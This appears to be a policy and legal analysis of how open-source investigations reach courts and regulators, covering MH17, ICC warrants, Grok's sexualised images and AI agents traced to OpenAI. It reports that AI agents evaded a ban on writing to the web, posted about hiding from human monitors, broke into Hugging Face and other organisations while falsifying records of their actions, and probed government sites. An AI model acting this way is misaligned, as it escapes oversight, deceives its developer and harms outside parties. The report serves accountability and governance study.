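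Hearsay may be less of an obstacle for machine records. In 2015 another appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, held that a pin Google Earth had automatically placed at a set of coordinates was not hearsay, because no person had made the statement. The same reasoning should cover entries a server writes in its log. It is less clear how judges would treat a message an AI agent composed, though a lawyer who only wants to show that the agent posted it doesn't need to rely on its truth.

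Expert opinion has to pass a harder test. Under Rule 702, the party calling an expert must show that the opinion is probably based on sufficient facts and a reliable method, reliably applied. Since the Supreme Court's 1993 *Daubert* decision, judges have considered whether the method has been tested and peer reviewed, how often it is wrong, what standards govern it and whether specialists accept it. Geolocation does well on the first factor because another analyst can repeat it with the same satellite images, but few investigators have measured how often they are wrong.

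### The Al-Werfalli warrants

In August 2017 the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for war crimes and other grave crimes, ordered the arrest of Mahmoud Al-Werfalli, a commander in Libya's Al-Saiqa Brigade. The court's *Warrant of Arrest* (2017) concerns 33 killings in seven incidents, all of them filmed and posted on social media. The judges took most details of the killings from the videos. In three incidents, for example, they saw Al-Werfalli sweep his left hand towards the ground just before other men fired, and inferred that he was ordering the executions.

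The judges also had witness interviews, the brigade's internal orders, posts by its media centre, and reports by international and non-governmental organisations. In their account of the seven incidents, they don't explain how anyone authenticated the clips. Opinio Juris' *And So It Begins… Social Media Evidence In An ICC Arrest Warrant* (2017) pointed out that it was unclear whether the brigade or someone else had posted them.

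The court was more explicit a year later, when it added the killing of ten blindfolded men outside a Benghazi mosque to the case. The judges found in the International Criminal Court's *Second Warrant of Arrest* (2018) that the video of the killing had "sufficient indicia of authenticity" for that stage of the proceedings. An independent institute had found no sign of forgery in the places, weapons or people shown, and a witness had confirmed the location.

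However, the camera showed the gunman mainly from behind, so the judges could not recognise his face and identified him from other evidence. A spokesman for the Libyan National Army, the coalition his brigade fought for, had announced that Al-Werfalli admitted the killings, and a letter apparently from its commander, Khalifa Haftar, also named him. A UN report supported this. The video established what had happened, and largely where, and statements from the suspect's own side connected him to it. In the wiki case, OpenAI's confirmation similarly settled what the posts alone could not.

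These findings needed only "reasonable grounds to believe", a much lower standard than a conviction requires, and no defence lawyer had challenged them. None will in Al-Werfalli's case, because gunmen killed him in 2021 and the court closed the case the next year. Some of the footage may still reach a trial. In August 2025 the court unsealed a warrant for another officer of the brigade, Saif Suleiman Sneidel. The prosecutor connects him with three executions and 23 deaths (International Criminal Court (2025)). The dates given in Libya Security Monitor's *LNA officer wanted on an unsealed ICC arrest warrant* match those of three incidents in the first Al-Werfalli warrant, in which one, two and 20 people died.

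### MH17 in a Dutch court

In November 2022 the District Court of The Hague convicted three men of murdering all 298 people on board Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 and acquitted a fourth, Oleg Pulatov. None of the four defendants attended the trial, and only Pulatov had lawyers to challenge the evidence.

Two sets of photographs of the missile's smoke trail show how the judges treated material from known and unknown sources. A resident of the town of Torez took the first set from his balcony. He testified and gave investigators his camera and memory card. The Public Prosecution Service (2021) told the court that the data showed the pictures were taken at 16:25:41 and 16:25:48. A forensic institute found no tampering, and the Dutch weather service checked the time.

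The second set of photographs came from the internet, and nobody identified the photographer. The District Court of The Hague's *Transcript of the MH17 judgment hearing* (2022) explains why the judges used it anyway. Features of the landscape placed the camera in a block of flats in Snizhne, another town, and the file was timestamped 16:22 on the day of the crash. Each set gave only a direction. When the judges considered both sets together with the slope of the land, the lines crossed just west of the village of Pervomaiskyi, where a witness known as M58 said he had seen the launcher.

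The judges also used photographs and videos of the launcher on the road. Outsiders could not have obtained much of the other evidence. State investigators supplied intercepted phone calls, phone-mast records and fragments of the missile, including one from the body of a crew member. The defence questioned the witness M58 for several days in front of an investigating judge. The court gave little weight to his estimates of times and distances, which had changed between interviews, but believed his account of the launch.

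Bellingcat had investigated the same events for years, and its method overlapped with the official one. Bellingcat's *The MH17 Trial Part 1* (2020) describes how the official investigators compared details in the intercepted calls with the known timing of battles, much as Bellingcat compares public sources. The official team could also examine the original recordings. The calls were the main evidence of what each defendant had done, which pictures of a launcher on a trailer could hardly have shown.

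Even with those powers, the state did not identify who had fired. Higgins's team went through 200 soldiers' social media posts in its work on Russia's 53rd brigade, according to the BBC's *MH17*. The judges said the file did not show what the crew had done, who gave the order or why. The official team, known as the JIT, stopped work in February 2023 because it had exhausted its leads and still lacked the evidence to prosecute anyone new, according to its *MH17 Rapport* (2023). The court could convict the men without knowing who fired because they had organised the launcher's transport or, in one case, commanded the forces that used it.

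The judges rejected the main alternative theory, which relied on work by Almaz-Antey, the company that makes the missile system. They accepted the company's expertise but did not consider it objective, because the Russian state owned it and it was under sanctions over the crash. They would still have given weight to its findings if its reasoning had been "clear, transparent and reproduceable", but experts from two other institutes said its methods were not transparent. An AI developer explaining its own incident is in much the same position as Almaz-Antey, and a court could reasonably demand the same openness.

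*The MH17-judgment* (van Oosten and Moerdijk, 2023) explains that the judges also found two procedural faults by the prosecutors. The prosecutors had named the suspects and shown their photographs at a press conference, and had put part of the evidence online in an interactive presentation during the trial. The judges found that neither fault made the trial unfair. Independent investigators have more freedom to publish, but if they release a video, they should expect a defence lawyer to ask whether a witness remembers the event itself or saw it in the video.

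### The 2025 judgment in Strasbourg

The European Court of Human Rights decides whether governments have violated human rights and does not convict individuals. On 9 July 2025 it ruled on four applications about events since 2014, three by Ukraine and one by the Netherlands (Khachatryan, *The Judgment in Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia*, 2025). It held Russia responsible for the downing of MH17 and for the additional suffering that Russia's denials and obstruction caused the victims' relatives (Government of the Netherlands, *European Court of Human Rights*, 2025).

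The European Court of Human Rights did not need to decide who had fired the missile, because, as its press release (2025) explains, Russia was responsible for both its own military and the separatists in eastern Ukraine. This made attribution easier than in the Dutch criminal trial, where each defendant's role mattered. For the same reason, a claim against a company for what its AI agents did might be simpler than a case against one of its engineers.

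The court had a "vast volume of evidence" and could draw on the Dutch investigation for MH17. ZMINA, a Ukrainian human-rights centre, says that Ukrainian groups made an important contribution to this evidence and cites an annex that lists the sources. ZMINA has a stake in that assessment, and the list doesn't show how much any one source influenced the judges. It is therefore hard to say how many of the court's findings depended on open-source work.

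According to the opening summary of *Case of Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (2025), judges at the European Court of Human Rights drew inferences from the limited access Russia gave independent monitors. Otherwise a government could benefit from keeping observers away. A court could draw similar inferences from a developer's refusal to produce its logs, although the European Court itself doesn't hear cases against private companies.

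Russia had stopped taking part before this stage of the case, so its lawyers did not contest the evidence. The judgment suggests that the court will consider a wide range of material, but it is weaker evidence that open-source findings can withstand a determined opponent.

### WhatsApp v. NSO Group

NSO contested the case WhatsApp brought against it in California. Citizen Lab helped identify victims, but the outcome depended mainly on the two companies' own records.

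In December 2024 Judge Phyllis Hamilton ruled for WhatsApp on liability without a trial, relying largely on evidence from NSO's own employees and documents about how Pegasus used WhatsApp's servers. Court-ordered disclosure, known as discovery, had forced NSO to answer questions, which no outside laboratory could have done. NSO had also failed to produce Pegasus's source code in a usable form. Hamilton called its offer to let an Israeli citizen inspect part of the code in Israel impracticable. As a penalty, she resolved a disputed point about WhatsApp's servers in California against NSO.

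In May 2025 a jury ordered NSO to pay WhatsApp $444,719 to cover its costs and about $167 million in punitive damages. That October Judge Hamilton cut the punitive damages to nine times the compensation, or $4,002,471, and permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp. NSO's appeal does not seem to have been decided.

Citizen Lab's work probably mattered more to public understanding of the attack than to the verdict. Before the damages trial, Judge Hamilton limited what the lawyers could say about NSO's customers and the people those customers had targeted, the subject Citizen Lab knew most about. WhatsApp could prove its own loss from the hours its staff had worked.

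Citizen Lab's forensic work was more central in London, where the Saudi satirist Ghanem Al-Masarir sued Saudi Arabia over spyware on his phones. In 2022 a High Court judge let the claim go ahead after considering expert evidence from Bill Marczak of Citizen Lab, and in January 2026 the court awarded Al-Masarir more than £3 million. The case shows that a court can accept outside forensics as proof of both the spyware and the state behind it. But Saudi Arabia had stopped defending the case before the final ruling, so the expert evidence was not fully contested.

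### How judges and jurors respond to video

Minogue and colleagues describe a mock hearing that tested how open-source evidence would fare when challenged. Bellingcat and the Global Legal Action Network, a group of human-rights lawyers, staged it in 2021 under English law before a real judge, Joanna Korner. The defendant was an invented Saudi pilot, but the case used a real video showing the aftermath of one air strike on Sana'a, Yemen, and then a second explosion. Nobody knew who had filmed it. Someone had joined two segments together, the original metadata was gone, and the uploader was hostile to the Saudi-led coalition.

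Korner admitted the video because other evidence supported it, including an analyst's report, separate posts about the attack, a doctor's statement about the casualties and the pilot's admission that he had taken part. She excluded the voices on the recording because she thought they would prejudice the jury more than help it.

She also accepted open-source analysis as a field of expertise. She compared it with evidence about drug prices or gangs from police officers, who may learn their subject through experience. The analyst had no technical knowledge of metadata or digital alteration, but she found him qualified to compare the video with other sources. Peer review was the only criterion for expert evidence that was not met.

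This is encouraging for investigators, but it was one judge's ruling in a shortened exercise. Three of the account's four writers work for the Global Legal Action Network, which had helped develop the method being tested. The defence also barely challenged the chain of custody, as the writers acknowledge.

AI has made convincing pictures much faster to produce, which also weakens one of Korner's reasons. She thought there had been too little time between the attack and the upload for a sophisticated fake. The same problem affects the Dutch judges' argument that nobody could have fabricated so much MH17 evidence so quickly without leaving a trace. Their other argument, that the evidence was of many different kinds, still holds, because a forger who can generate a video in a minute still can't put a matching record in a phone company's files.

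A jury might see such a video differently from a judge. In Articles of War's *Strengthening Atrocity Cases with Digital Open Source Investigations*, Koenig and Lindsay Freeman warn that videos "do not speak for themselves" and can have disproportionate influence. Experiments with members of the public support the first point:

- Kahan, Hoffman and Braman (2009), in *Whose Eyes Are You Going to Believe?*, showed 1,350 Americans police footage of a car chase that the US Supreme Court had thought open to only one reasonable reading. Most agreed with the court, but people's views varied with their politics and background.
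- Turner and colleagues (2019), in *Body camera footage leads to lower judgments of intent than dash camera footage*, ran eight experiments with 2,119 participants. People who saw an incident through an officer's body camera thought the officer had acted less intentionally than people who saw it from a dashboard camera.

Neither study used bystanders' footage from a war, and the participants did not deliberate as a jury would. Still, the second result is a reason to look for footage from more than one angle.

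A party can also claim that genuine evidence is fake. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested this tactic in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Politicians who dismissed a true scandal as misinformation gained support among people who had read about the scandal, but hardly any among those who had seen it on video. The participants judged politicians, not defendants, and the experiments predate today's video generators. If jurors respond similarly, the tactic could be especially useful to AI companies, because the evidence of a chatbot's or agent's behaviour is usually text.

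Judges don't have to accept a claim that a recording is a deepfake. In 2023 lawyers for Tesla argued that recorded statements by Elon Musk about its cars might be deepfakes, and a California judge called the argument "deeply troubling". McDermott Rees and Koenig, in *How to navigate open source evidence in an era of deepfakes*, describe a case in which police in Pennsylvania arrested a woman for allegedly creating deepfakes of her daughter's cheerleading rivals, but the videos turned out to be real. McDermott Rees and Koenig also worry that jurors will come to expect a result from a detection program and distrust a video without one. They would rather have an investigator explain in person how a video was checked, which seems sensible given how badly detectors perform.

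### Rules and first rulings on AI evidence

American rule-makers have drafted two responses to AI evidence. One, proposed Rule 707, covers machine output that would count as expert opinion if a person gave it. A party offering such output without an expert would have to show that it meets Rule 702's reliability test. Simple scientific instruments would be exempt. Public comment ran from August 2025 to February 2026, and under the usual timetable the rule could not take effect before December 2027.

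The rule would affect only some of the evidence in the AI investigations of 2026. A detector's rating that the RubyGems code was machine-written is an opinion, so a lawyer couldn't simply hand the jury a printout of it. The packages themselves would only need authentication, because they are not opinions.

The second draft, an addition to Rule 901, deals with alleged deepfakes. A party who calls an item an AI fabrication would first have to produce enough evidence for a jury to find that it was fabricated. The other side would then have to show that the item was more likely genuine than not. The committee held this draft in reserve and did not publish it for comment. If adopted, it would stop a company from casting doubt on a transcript merely by pointing out that transcripts can be forged.

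Meanwhile, judges have applied the existing rules. In 2024 a Washington state court refused to admit an AI-enhanced copy of a bystander's phone video in a murder case, because video forensics specialists had not accepted the technique. In September 2025 a California judge dismissed a housing dispute, *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, after finding that the plaintiffs had submitted deepfake testimony.

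Outsiders' tests of a chatbot have also persuaded a court. The German music-rights society GEMA sued OpenAI after simple prompts led ChatGPT to reproduce the lyrics of nine songs. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled for GEMA on the main points, reasoning that the lyrics were too long and complex to match by chance. It also rejected the argument that users were responsible for the output because they had written the prompts. The ruling was open to appeal. The case concerned what a model contained, which anyone can test again, rather than what an agent did on a particular day. No court seems to have ruled on an outsider's attribution of an AI agent to a company that denied running it.

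### What a court would need to attribute an AI incident

Suppose OpenAI had denied everything, and the owner of the German wiki had sued it in an American court for the cost of cleaning up. The judge would probably admit the posts if the owner produced the original database and explained how the software records edits. Since 2017, US rules have let a qualified person certify such records in writing, and certify a copy by its hash, so the owner might not have to appear in court to authenticate them. The investigators' republished copy would be less useful, because they had removed the records of the human visitors whose addresses supported the attribution.

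Even if a court admitted the posts, the owner in a civil case would still have to show that OpenAI more likely than not ran the agents. Even an uncertain attribution might meet that standard. The visits from OpenAI-linked addresses just before the posts stopped would be stronger evidence than the agents' names, which would carry little weight for the reason given in *Vayner*.

OpenAI's lawyers would ask how often the investigators' method gives the wrong answer. No one seems to have published an error rate for attributing agents, but investigators could measure one. They could collect traces whose origin is known, add forgeries like the fake crawlers that GreyNoise found, and have analysts attribute them without seeing the answers. They would need roughly 300 cases without a mistake to show that the error rate was probably below 1 percent. The forgeries would have to be good, because a careful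 impostor could still fool analysts who did well on easy cases.

Someone would then have to defend the method under questioning. One of the wiki researchers could explain the search and the reasoning, and the site's owner could explain the log. The use of Kimi K3 would raise few difficulties, because the model suggested where to look and the researchers checked the site themselves. If a model had instead read thousands of posts and sorted them by author, the defence would want to question someone who had checked a sample of its work. A pseudonymous Discord volunteer who won't testify can supply a lead, but it would be a problem if nobody else could explain a crucial step. Having a witness who can testify matters even more in American criminal trials, where the defence usually has a right to question the analyst behind a forensic report.

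The owner would also want the developer's logs, which could confirm who ran the agents and might show whether staff knew of the posts and failed to act. That would matter if the claim depended on carelessness. A jury would probably never hear what Reuters' unnamed insiders said about this, but the owner's lawyers could question OpenAI's officials under oath.

A developer may no longer have the logs. US federal courts can tell a jury to assume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the party that lost them, but only if that party destroyed them intending to keep them from the other side. Routine deletion after 30 days would rarely meet that test unless the developer already had reason to expect a lawsuit. An early written request to preserve the records could give it that reason.

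## How regulators and governments have responded

A court can decide only the cases that people bring to it, but a regulator can open an investigation itself and demand records that outsiders never see. An investigator's finding can reach officials in several ways:

- In a complaint, a person or group alleges that a company broke a rule. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, for example, users of an online platform can complain to their national regulator.
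- In a tip, they pass on evidence without asking for a ruling. EU regulators have also approved some groups as "trusted flaggers", and platforms must give priority to their reports of illegal content.
- In a request for information, officials ask a company for documents or answers. Depending on the law, the company may be free to refuse or may risk a fine.
- In a formal investigation, officials decide whether the company broke the law, after it has had a chance to answer their evidence.
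- At a hearing, legislators question witnesses in public. A committee of the US Congress can issue a subpoena, but a company can ignore a letter from a single member.

Sexualised images that people made with Grok had led to a formal investigation by mid-January 2026. Officials have moved more slowly on the AI agents that outsiders traced to OpenAI.

### What the Grok studies counted

Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok, a chatbot built into X. In late December 2025, many X users began asking Grok to undress the women and children in other people's photographs, and Grok posted the altered pictures publicly. It was already clear which system had made the pictures, so researchers concentrated on how many there were.

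On 5 January, AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates platforms' algorithms, published *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026). The study collected about 20,000 images that Grok posted between 25 December and 1 January at the request of some 8,500 users. Google's Gemini model classified 53 percent of them as showing people in "minimal attire", such as underwear or bikinis, and 2 percent as showing someone who looked 18 or younger. Bouchaud then checked the images of apparent minors by hand and found 30 of girls or young women in minimal attire.

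CCDH, the non-profit that X had sued over earlier reports, published a larger estimate on 22 January. It randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January. A New York Times article included in a hearing record (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) reports that about 65 percent of the sample was sexualised, including 101 images of children. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the exact count, 12,995, and CCDH's resulting estimate of just over 3 million sexualised images. The same calculation gives about 23,000 sexualised images of children.

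Since CCDH's sample was random, anyone can work out its sampling error. For the 65 percent, the 95 percent margin is:

1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35 / 20,000) ≈ 0.007, or 0.7 percentage points

That is about 30,000 images either way in an estimate of 3 million. The estimate for children, roughly 19,000 to 28,000, is much less precise because it depends on only 101 images.

Classification errors could matter more than sampling error. CCDH used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, which had an F1 score of 95 percent, according to Red Hot Cyber. F1 combines the share of flagged images that are really sexualised with the share of sexualised images that the model flags. If both shares were 95 percent, false alarms and missed images would cancel out in the total. But the score would be the same if 92 percent of flagged images were sexualised and the model caught 98 percent of all sexualised images, and the true total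 would then be about 2.8 million. CCDH also checked by hand every image the model flagged as showing a child, which removes false alarms but doesn't find children the model missed.

AI Forensics did not take a random sample, so this formula doesn't apply to its results. Bouchaud says the collection was not exhaustive and makes no claims about images outside it. A manual check of 100 images confirmed the main percentages, but with so few images it can be off by about 10 percentage points.

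The studies differ most on children. Bouchaud's 30 images are 0.15 percent of the collection, while CCDH's 101 are 0.5 percent of its sample. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. But the studies covered different days, and an image can be sexualised without showing anyone in minimal attire.

Others soon stated the figures more strongly than the researchers had. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) calls all 3 million images "non-consensual", although CCDH had not assessed consent, according to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) states that Grok generated "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. CCDH's figure was a central estimate, not a minimum, and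 it counted sexualised images, a broader category than the criminal one. If an official repeated either version, X could easily attack the mistake.

Both studies also covered only what Grok posted publicly on X. Later in January, Grok's official account announced that users had generated more than 5.5 billion images in 30 days, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*. If that is right, outsiders could see well under 1 percent of those images.

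### What X changed, and who checked

*Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes X's first apparent admission, a post by Grok's account about "lapses in safeguards". A language model may have written the post, so it is poor evidence of what the company knew. Musk said that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, which put the responsibility on users.

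Some of those users can be identified. The Centre for Information Resilience (CIR) analysed data from 7 January, and its *Grok’d* reports full or partial location data for 20 of the accounts that made the most requests. That could help police find suspects in countries where making such images is a crime, but it doesn't show whether X had taken reasonable precautions, which is the question for regulators.

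X limited Grok's image feature to paying users on 9 January. On 14 January it said it had stopped Grok's account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that the separate Grok app still undressed people in photos.

AI Forensics measured again and found that the share had fallen below 10 percent by 13 and 14 January, according to its *AI-Generated Image Abuse*, so X's changes seem to have worked on X itself. However, Grok's own website and app could still produce full nudity and sexual acts. On 19 January the group was still finding images of people who looked like minors, and it reported them to French regulators and to Point de Contact, a trusted flagger. Repeating a measurement after a company announces a fix is among the most useful things an outside group can do, because regulators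 can then compare the result with what the company promised.

### What the authorities did and decided

French ministers reported X to prosecutors on 2 January, and India's government sent the company a formal notice the same day. Both acted before AI Forensics published anything. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok about a week later.

Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Ofcom (2026) says it sent X legally binding requests for information the following week. The European Commission ordered X on 8 January to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of the year, and opened a formal case on 26 January (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission wants to establish whether X assessed the risks before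 adding Grok to its platform. On 3 February, Britain's data protection regulator opened its own investigation and French police searched X's offices in Paris.

Neither Ofcom nor the Commission seems to have reached a final decision. In October Ofcom began deciding whether X broke the law, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). It also dropped age checks from the case after X changed its systems. Vergnolle was still treating the Commission's case as open on 3 December. An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect that week.

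Such cases often take years. The European Commission opened an investigation of Meta in April 2024 and issued preliminary findings about scam advertisements only this month (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Meta can now examine the file and reply before the Commission can impose a fine of up to 6 percent of the company's worldwide turnover.

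The law also limited how officials could act on findings. Britain's Online Safety Act covers images that users share with each other, but it generally doesn't cover images that a chatbot makes for one person, unless they are pornographic. Ofcom said in February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service. AI Forensics had found the most explicit images on that service, so Ofcom had the least power to act on the group's strongest evidence.

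### Whose evidence the officials used

Ofcom wrote that it had acted on "concerning reports" but did not name a study or give a figure. The Commission wrote in its case summary that the risks "seem to have materialised", also without giving figures. Both then used their own powers to collect evidence from X.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, came closer to citing a study when he opened an investigation of xAI on 14 January. His announcement mentioned an analysis of 20,000 images from between Christmas and New Year, more than half of which showed people in minimal clothing. It did not name AI Forensics, but the details match. CCDH's estimate entered the House Judiciary Committee's record through the New York Times article, so it is available to legislators, but that doesn't mean they accepted it.

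Regulators have good reason to gather their own evidence. X, for example, can see every image, including deleted ones, and could challenge an outside estimate on appeal. Unlike civil-society groups, regulators can also obtain orders for company data. X, Meta and TikTok went to court over Ofcom's demands for data on content moderation and lost, according to Law360's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands*.

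Outsiders may never learn how much their work contributed. Someone asked Ofcom, under Britain's freedom-of-information law, for its early messages to X and details of X's risk assessment. Ofcom confirmed that it held the information but said another law prohibits it from releasing what it obtains from a company through its regulatory work (*Freedom of Information request*, 2026).

Regulators can also use civil-society studies to judge a company's own risk assessments. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their services create. Sarah K (2026) reports in *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* that the Commission called one of Meta's assessments "incomplete and arbitrary", partly because Meta had not properly considered outside evidence about children under 13. Sarah K writes for CCDH, which benefits if regulators value outside research,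 but the Commission's criticism of Meta is on record. X may face a similar problem. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and that one classified the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

### The European response to OpenAI's agents

The Commission already knew about one agent incident when the researchers published their findings on the German wiki on 4 September, because OpenAI had reported the attack on Hugging Face to its AI Office. The main steps since then are:

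- On 7 September Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "monitoring the situation closely". The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) calls this an investigation, but Regnier's words describe something less formal.
- On 11 September Regnier said it was "high time" for AI companies to get their models under control. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, points out that he also mentioned the power to recall a model, which the Commission had not previously done in connection with particular incidents.
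- On 9 October Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said that the AI Office had sent its first formal requests for information. They cover security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models.
- In early December the Commission was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that formal cases could open this month, with possible fines of up to 3 percent of yearly sales. They may slip to January, according to Faisal (2026), in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*.

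It is unclear whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident to the AI Office. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, writes that the Commission confirmed receiving a report about the incident but wouldn't say when. Eleven days later, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* said that OpenAI had not reported it. Some outlets may have confused the wiki report with the Hugging Face report, or the Commission may not have counted what it received as a formal notification. The date matters because a report that OpenAI sent after 4 September would have given the Commission little information that wasn't already in the press.

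The Commission was clearer about the RubyGems packages. A spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not filed a formal report. OpenAI said its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and that it couldn't confirm they had tried to exploit security flaws.

The formal requests apparently concern other incidents. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office is examining the Hugging Face attack and the Anthropic model that broke into three outside organisations. Both companies had disclosed those events themselves and voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient.

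Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act applies, because it exempts research and testing. The Commission may still have grounds to act in the Hugging Face case, because some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

### Australia, Washington and OpenAI's framework

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced on 23 September that OpenAI's agents had got into several government websites. By then, Transluce had seen only a failed attempt to get into one, so the government must have had other evidence, perhaps from its own logs or from OpenAI.

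In the United States, Transluce told the Department of Education on 25 September about the requests that agents had sent to the department's civil-rights data site. According to Cable and colleagues, a spokesperson replied that the department had observed no impact on its services. The reply establishes that the site kept working, but not whether anyone had searched the logs for a successful intrusion. Cable and colleagues also found that agents had probed, without hacking, sites at the White House, the Departments of War, Justice and Commerce, and agencies in five states. They found no sign that the agents had obtained non-public information, which may explain the mild reaction.

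Two Democratic members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, had already written to OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack to ask whether it knew of similar incidents. Ryan says the company refused to answer, and he promised hearings if Democrats won the House. They won it in November, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, and take control in January 2027. A committee could then ask OpenAI's officials under oath what they knew about the wiki when the letter arrived.

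OpenAI described the wiki incident as "misalignment", meaning that a model did not follow human intentions, and argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such events. On 16 September, 12 days after the researchers' report, it published further cases and a framework meant to speed up its reporting. The framework is probably the most concrete change any company made in response to the outside findings, but it is voluntary, so OpenAI can change it and decide which incidents qualify. Thomas Larsen, one of the wiki researchers, told Axios that OpenAI should have reported the incident immediately.

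### Who must report an incident

Three laws require developers of the most powerful models to report incidents to officials:

| Law | What developers must report | Recipient and deadline | Can outsiders report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | "Serious incidents" | The AI Office, "without undue delay" | They can send evidence, but they have no right to a formal ruling |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | "Critical safety incidents" | The state's Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days, or any suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Yes, through a channel that is open to the public |
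| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Incidents defined much as in California | A new state office, within 72 hours | Probably, since the amended text largely follows California's |

Nolan gives European deadlines of two to 15 days for reporting serious AI incidents. These deadlines come from a voluntary code of practice that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, not from Article 55 of the EU AI Act.

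Under the AI Act, an incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Thousands of posts on a nearly abandoned wiki don't obviously qualify. The RubyGems attack is a stronger candidate because it closed the site to new users for four days, though that may not count as serious harm to property. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

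Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, one of the groups that OpenAI subpoenaed, told Nolan that American transparency laws "wouldn't actually cover these events". New York's law was not yet in force, so the claim depends mainly on SB 53, which defines a critical safety incident as any of the following:

1. Someone gets unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
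2. A catastrophic risk causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour don't count.

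Nobody was hurt in the wiki incident, and nobody had stolen a model, so only the rule on deception could apply. The agents got around a ban on writing to the web, and some of their posts discussed hiding from human monitors. The exception for tests wouldn't help OpenAI, because the agents' task was to look up data. But it is hard to argue that sharing quiz answers showed a materially greater risk of 50 deaths. Johnston therefore seems right about the wiki, although a regulator who read the rule broadly could disagree.

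The claim is weaker for the Hugging Face attack, in which agents broke into another company and falsified part of the record of their own actions. That looks much more like deceiving the developer in a dangerous way. Even so, OpenAI would have been the first to judge whether it met the definition.

A 15-day deadline for reporting the wiki incident would have expired on 6 July, two months before the public learned of it, if the definitions had covered the incident and the visitors from OpenAI-linked addresses on 21 June were staff who understood what they saw. The public still might not have learned of it then, because California keeps individual reports confidential and publishes only anonymised summaries.

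California's public channel is the most useful of these provisions for civil society. A group that uses it must explain why an event meets the definition, which is hard without the developer's logs. The wiki researchers, for example, could have shown that agents evaded a restriction but not whether they had deceived OpenAI.

### Amodei's proposal and the charge of regulatory capture

In November, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for stronger rules. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law that would require leading developers to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their laboratories. Under it, the government could block dangerous training, and developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

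Evaluators with a legal right to work inside a developer would not need its invitation, as METR and Redwood Research did in the Hugging Face inquiry. David Krueger, a researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that groups like METR and Redwood want to stay "in the company's good graces". Casar also wrote to OpenAI to object to the inquiry's limited scope. If the law let evaluators choose their own subjects, an evaluator already working inside OpenAI in June could have asked about the wiki at the time.

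Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape regulation to serve themselves. The concern is reasonable, because Anthropic can afford risk assessments and resident evaluators more easily than a small competitor, and it knows better than any legislator which rules would burden it least. A company that has already published many of its own incidents may also look better than its rivals under a disclosure law.

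On the other hand, the plan is for leading developers, not start-ups, and a government that can block training can block Anthropic's. Whether the law would serve the industry depends largely on details such as who picks and pays the evaluators, and whether they can publish without a developer's permission. Sacks would have a strong case if the companies chose the evaluators and approved their reports, but a much less convincing one if a public body chose them and they could publish criticism. Either way, a law could give outside groups a right to submit evidence to the evaluators, who could compare it with internal logs.

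### What came before official action

Officials reacted fastest to findings of conduct that was plainly illegal and harmed identifiable people. Sexualised images of children are a crime in most countries, and Ofcom, the Commission and French prosecutors already had powers over X. When agents posted quiz answers on a wiki, officials first had to ask whether any law applied.

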